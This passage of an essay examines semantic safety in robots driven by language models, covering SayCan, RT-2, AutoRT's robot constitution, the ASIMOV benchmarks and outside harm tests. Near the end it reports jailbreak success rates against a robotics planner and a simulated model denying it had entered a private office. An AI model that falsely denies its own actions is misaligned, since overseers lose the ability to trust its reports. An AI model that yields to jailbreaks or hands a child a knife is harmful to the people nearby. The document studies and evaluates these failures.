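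The strongest evidence from outside a laboratory is a trial with Mercedes-Benz that Google announced in November 2026. The fullest account is a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). At the plants in Kecskemét and Sindelfingen, Apollo 2 humanoids took metal brackets from bins of loose parts and placed them in containers in the order the production line would need them. They succeeded 96 per cent of the time when the ER model and the VLA worked together.

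Google calls the trial a proof of concept. According to 凤凰网, the company has not published how long the task took, how many attempts the robots made or how fast the line was running. Nobody can judge how precise the 96 per cent is without the number of attempts, and the missing speed also prevents any comparison between the robots and the people who normally do the job.

The meaning of the 96 per cent figure also depends on what counts as one success. If it refers to single brackets and a container holds ten, the robot would fill about 66 per cent of containers without a mistake (0.96^10), assuming errors are independent. If it refers to whole containers, the robot is far more reliable.

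## Why a feasible action can still be unsafe

The 96 per cent from the Mercedes-Benz trial is a success rate, like nearly every figure in the SayCan, RT-1 and RT-2 papers. It measures how often the robot did what someone wanted, but not whether the robot should have done it.

*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) uses the term semantic safety for avoiding actions whose harm depends on what things are and on context. A robot shouldn't put a soft toy on a hot stove, serve peanuts to someone with a nut allergy, point a knife at a person or tip a full wine glass while carrying it. There are too many such constraints to list in full.

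Physical safety, an older concern, covers collisions, contact force and balance. An arm that gently lowers a soft toy onto a hot stove can pass every test of that kind, because it hits nothing, presses lightly and stays upright. The action is also feasible, but it is dangerous because toys burn and this stove is on, and a force sensor detects neither fact. Whether an action is safe can also depend on context. In one of Sermanet and colleagues' examples, picking up a chainsaw to cut off a table leg is fine for a demolition robot but not for a robot butler clearing the dinner table.

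### The toy, the stove and SayCan

The case for checking harm separately has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A language model now chooses the robot's actions, which a programmer used to fix in advance.
2. Grounding, as SayCan does it, checks only whether an action can succeed.
3. Many harmful actions can succeed.
4. So grounding will let some harmful actions through, and something else has to catch them.

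This argument is an inference from how the early systems work. Parada doesn't make it in her posts of March 2025 or July 2026.

Suppose SayCan's robot is holding a soft toy and has one skill for putting it in a basket and another for putting it on the stove. SayCan gave all placing skills a fixed affordance of 1.0, so the choice between these two depends only on their language scores. If the request is to tidy up, the LLM might give the basket and the stove illustrative scores of 0.4 and 0.001, and the robot would put the toy in the basket.

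Given that result, one could object that a separate check is unnecessary, because the LLM was trained on a great deal of text about stoves and already gives the harmful step a lower score. This objection is stronger now than it was in 2022. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) gave five current models from the AI company Anthropic written descriptions of six everyday scenarios, and the models' answers were nearly always safe.

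SayCan's language score measures how well a skill fits the request, so a harmful request raises the score of the harmful skill. If someone tells the robot to put the toy on the stove, that skill might get a language score of 0.8. The formula's only way to decline is to select "done", but "done" has a fixed affordance of 0.1, so any placing skill with a language score above 0.1 will beat it.

The text may also leave out what makes an action harmful. SayCan's LLM had no camera, so it could not tell a hot stove from a cold one. Deleting "put the toy on the stove" from the list of skills wouldn't solve this, because the robot could get the same result by combining two skills that are harmless by themselves, "go to the stove" and then "put down the toy".

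The objection is partly right. An LLM may well know enough to check whether an action is harmful, but it has to be prompted to do so, and SayCan prompted it only for the next step.

### What changes with RT-2

SayCan produced a plan in words, which a person or another program could read before the arm moved. RT-2 can act without writing a plan, and nobody can apply a rule about toys and stoves to the numbers that encode its actions alone.

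RT-2 has an advantage over SayCan's LLM because it receives camera images of the stove and may have learned from web data that a glowing ring is hot. However, it learned to move from demonstrations in which people carried out requests, so it has no examples to copy when the right response is to keep the arm still.

A robot can also cause harm through how it moves. The request "Pass me the knife" and the plan for it are both innocent, but the gripper's rotation determines whether the blade points at someone. A check that only reads the plan would miss this in SayCan too. To catch it, a check would have to predict the movement or monitor the arm.

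Later models again produce some text between instruction and action. The VLA in Gemini Robotics 1.5 can write out its reasoning before it moves, and Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* presents this as a gain for safety as well as transparency. In one example, a model watches a video of a child near an electrical outlet, identifies electric shock as the risk, and gives 3.5 seconds as the last moment to intervene. However, written reasoning is a useful check on a robot's own actions only if its movements follow that reasoning.

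### Parada on safety, and the first robot constitution

In her March 2025 post, Parada describes a layered approach to safety, "from low-level motor control to high-level semantic understanding". The robot's controllers handle physical safety in the lower layers, and the ER model assesses whether an action is safe in context.

Parada writes that earlier work on the upper layer had steered an LLM towards safer tasks by giving it a "Robot Constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language modelled on Isaac Asimov's Three Laws. She doesn't name that work, but her description fits *AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, 2024), which appeared the year after RT-2. SayCan and RT-2 had no constitution. Parada did not co-write *AutoRT*, but four of the five people who designed or implemented the SayCan method did.

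AutoRT sent robots around office buildings to gather training data with little supervision. Over seven months, 53 robots made about 77,000 attempts at tasks in four buildings. One person typically watched three to five mobile robots at a time. The robots had to find their own tasks, so the team needed a way to rule out bad ones:

1. A VLM describes what the camera sees and names five objects.
2. An LLM receives this description along with the constitution and proposes tasks.
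3. A second LLM prompt, again with the constitution, goes through the proposals. For each one, the LLM either picks a way of carrying it out (a human operator, a scripted grasping routine or RT-2) or gives a reason for rejecting it.
4. AutoRT picks at random from the tasks that remain.

The constitution had three main kinds of rule. Foundational rules adapted Asimov's laws. Safety rules steered the robots away from people, animals, sharp or fragile objects and electrical equipment. Embodiment rules described the robot's limits, such as its maximum load and its single arm. A person could also add an overall command.

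The embodiment rules concern feasibility and the safety rules concern harm, so AutoRT checked tasks for harm before RT-2 received them, which SayCan had not done. Confusingly, the AutoRT paper calls the whole filtering step "affordance", while SayCan had used the word only for the chance of success.

The safety rules were broad. Avoiding all sharp objects keeps a robot from pointing a knife at anyone, but also from chopping vegetables. That is acceptable for collecting data in an office but much less so for a kitchen helper. The rules also applied to the task as worded, and the constitution played no part once the arm was moving. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that foundation models come with "no guarantees on safety" even when well prompted, so they added conventional robot controls.

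AutoRT's record is weak evidence about harm because the robots usually failed, and a robot that can rarely pick up the toy is unlikely to burn it. In these unfamiliar settings, RT-2 succeeded in 4.7 per cent of its 936 attempts. The scripted routine, which made most of AutoRT's attempts, succeeded 21 per cent of the time. The robots of 2026 would be a much harder test of the same rules.

### Rules made from imagined accidents

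The AutoRT team wrote its constitution by hand. Parada's March 2025 post also announced a way of generating constitutions from data, which Sermanet and colleagues describe. The method starts with an ordinary picture of a home or office. A VLM proposes a dangerous change, such as adding a small child or a chainsaw, and an image generator edits the picture to match. The VLM then generates contexts for the new scene, good and bad instructions for each context, and rules that would prevent the bad ones. One rule forbids the robot to point a running chainsaw at any living being.

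This produces too many rules to read comfortably. In one version, an LLM condensed 765 of them into 306 lines. The method that worked best built up a constitution gradually, adding a rule only if it neither repeated nor conflicted with the existing ones.

Another process amends the rules. An LLM looks for a situation where a rule gives the wrong answer, rewrites the rule to cover it and tries again. Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to injure a human, so a robot surgeon that followed it strictly might refuse to perform a life-saving operation. The amended law requires the robot to minimise harm. Amending one generated constitution raised its score from 68.7 to 80.6 per cent.

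The best score for any constitution on Sermanet and colleagues' ASIMOV benchmark was 84.3 per cent. The benchmark's questions come from the altered pictures, from injury reports collected at about 100 American hospitals, and from ethical dilemmas, some of them based on science fiction. Each question describes a situation and an instruction, and the model answers whether the instruction violates the constitution. The score is the share of answers that agree with people's judgement of whether the instruction is desirable.

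The 84.3 per cent figure measures how often the model agreed with people about described scenes, not how often a robot acted safely. "Desirable" is also broader than "safe", since it includes preferences unrelated to injury. The model disagreed with people on about one question in six, and a single figure doesn't separate the cases where it was too cautious from those where it approved something dangerous. Choosing the best of many constitutions on the same benchmark probably also inflates the result a little.

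Sermanet and colleagues found that a model could often answer their picture questions from the text alone, so they collected another set by hand that can't be answered without the picture. One instruction is "Place finger under this", which is harmless or not depending on what "this" is.

They report that a robot could use a constitution to reject forbidden actions, but they don't offer these constitutions for use where safety must be guaranteed. They propose a separate, protected "safety brain" that would check each instruction from the main model before it reaches the robot's body. They had built only part of this, some secondary checks against a constitution.

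### From scenes to tool calls

Google DeepMind's later benchmarks are closer to what a robot does. For the second version of ASIMOV, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues turned injury reports and safety constraints into realistic images and videos in which a safe situation becomes unsafe. According to the project's page, *ASIMOV Benchmarkv2*, they tested whether models perceive the risk, reason about it and trigger an intervention.

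*ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots after they go into use, identifies three gaps in the results. Models understood danger better in text than in video, and none reasoned adequately about the limits of a particular robot body. The smaller models that run on a robot's own hardware also scored lower than large cloud models, which is a problem because robots need fast answers and small models are the ones that can give them.

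ASIMOV-Agentic followed in July 2026. It tests the ER model as a planner that sends instructions to a VLA. Parada lists three of the abilities it measures: refusing unsafe tool calls, predicting whether a task is possible, and asking a person to step in when the model is uncertain. SayCan estimated whether a task was possible but could not do the other two.

Her launch post includes no scores for the new benchmark, which Google covers in a separate safety report. She calls the new ER model Google's safest robotics model so far on two other measures, following safety constraints and noticing people nearby. Google reports that the model stopped a humanoid robot when someone came close and let it resume only once the area was clear.

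Google DeepMind is more guarded elsewhere. It notes that the same ability in the earlier 1.5 models is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The model card for its newer planner, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), forbids safety-critical uses. These include use in any area where safety protocols are vital and a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone or damage property, which might cover many kitchens if read strictly.

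The most recent benchmark, ASIMOV-Jailbreak, came out with Gemini Robotics 2.5 in November 2026. A jailbreak is an input designed to make a model do something it should refuse. Sermanet and colleagues had already pointed to a 2024 demonstration that jailbreaks work on commercial robots. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) reports company figures of 99.5 per cent resistance for Gemini 4 Argon, a general-purpose model, and 82 per cent for Gemini Robotics ER 2.

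The higher figure is for Argon, which DeepMind described as a simulation engine that had helped to develop the VLA it was launching, and not for the VLA itself. DeepMind also did not identify the figure as a score on ASIMOV-Jailbreak. The lower figure is for the planner that outside developers have been able to use since July, and it means that nearly one attempt in five succeeded. The benchmark is open source, so outsiders can now run the test themselves.

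*ARC* calls ASIMOV-Agentic "necessary but insufficient" because it evaluates a model under test conditions and doesn't settle what a particular robot may do at a particular site. *ARC* is promoting its own scheme to fill that gap, but the point is sound. Sermanet and colleagues similarly note that a factory may want every robot to freeze when a person is near, while a hospital may need its robots to keep working among people.

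### What outside tests have found

Critics outside Google had raised broader concerns before most of these benchmarks existed. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024), which Andrew Hundt co-wrote, built on an earlier finding that one robotics algorithm identified images of Black people as "human" less often than images of other people. That finding came from a small set of tasks unlike a robot's usual dealings with people, so Hundt and his co-authors tested LLMs on more typical ones, including how close to stand to someone, which facial expression to show, whom to rescue and how to help at home. They called for comprehensive and routine risk assessments.

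Discrimination is one way a feasible action can be unsafe. A robot can complete every task while keeping further away from one group of people than from another, and this would not show up in its success rate or collision sensor readings.

A test on real hardware followed in September 2026. In RoboHarm, a benchmark from the group Robocurve, three AI models controlled two-armed robots and repeatedly received five deliberately hazardous tasks. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports only 22 explicit refusals in 300 trials, 20 of them from one model on one task. The refusal count does not measure how often the robots caused harm, because a robot can fail at a dangerous task without refusing it.

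Popular AI concludes that refusal is a weak safeguard and that the machines need built-in limits. Limits on speed, force and reach would help prevent a stabbing but would do little about the peanuts, since serving them takes no more force than serving anything else.

The second half of Bhamidipaty and colleagues' study tests most directly whether a model that judges a scene well also behaves safely in it. They gave the same models control of a simulated robot in the scenarios that the models had handled so well in writing. The models often failed to understand their surroundings and became much less safe. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the scenarios to expose failures, so the numbers don't estimate how often this would happen in a home. But they show that a good score on written questions can greatly overstate how safely the same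 model will control a robot.

Not every failure comes from misreading the scene. In 62 of 100 simulations, Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office, although it knew or suspected that it had. This matters for any safeguard that relies on the robot's own account of what it did.

Testing a policy's safety on a real robot is difficult because the test could endanger people, such as a toddler in the room. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, the Gemini Robotics Team (2025) proposes using a video-generation model to predict the results of a policy's movements. Researchers had mostly used such models for situations close to the training data, but the team argues that the models can cover the full range of tests. Such a simulator could test a policy near a hot stove without risk to anyone, provided that the video matches what would really happen, for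 example by showing a toy catching fire when a real one would.
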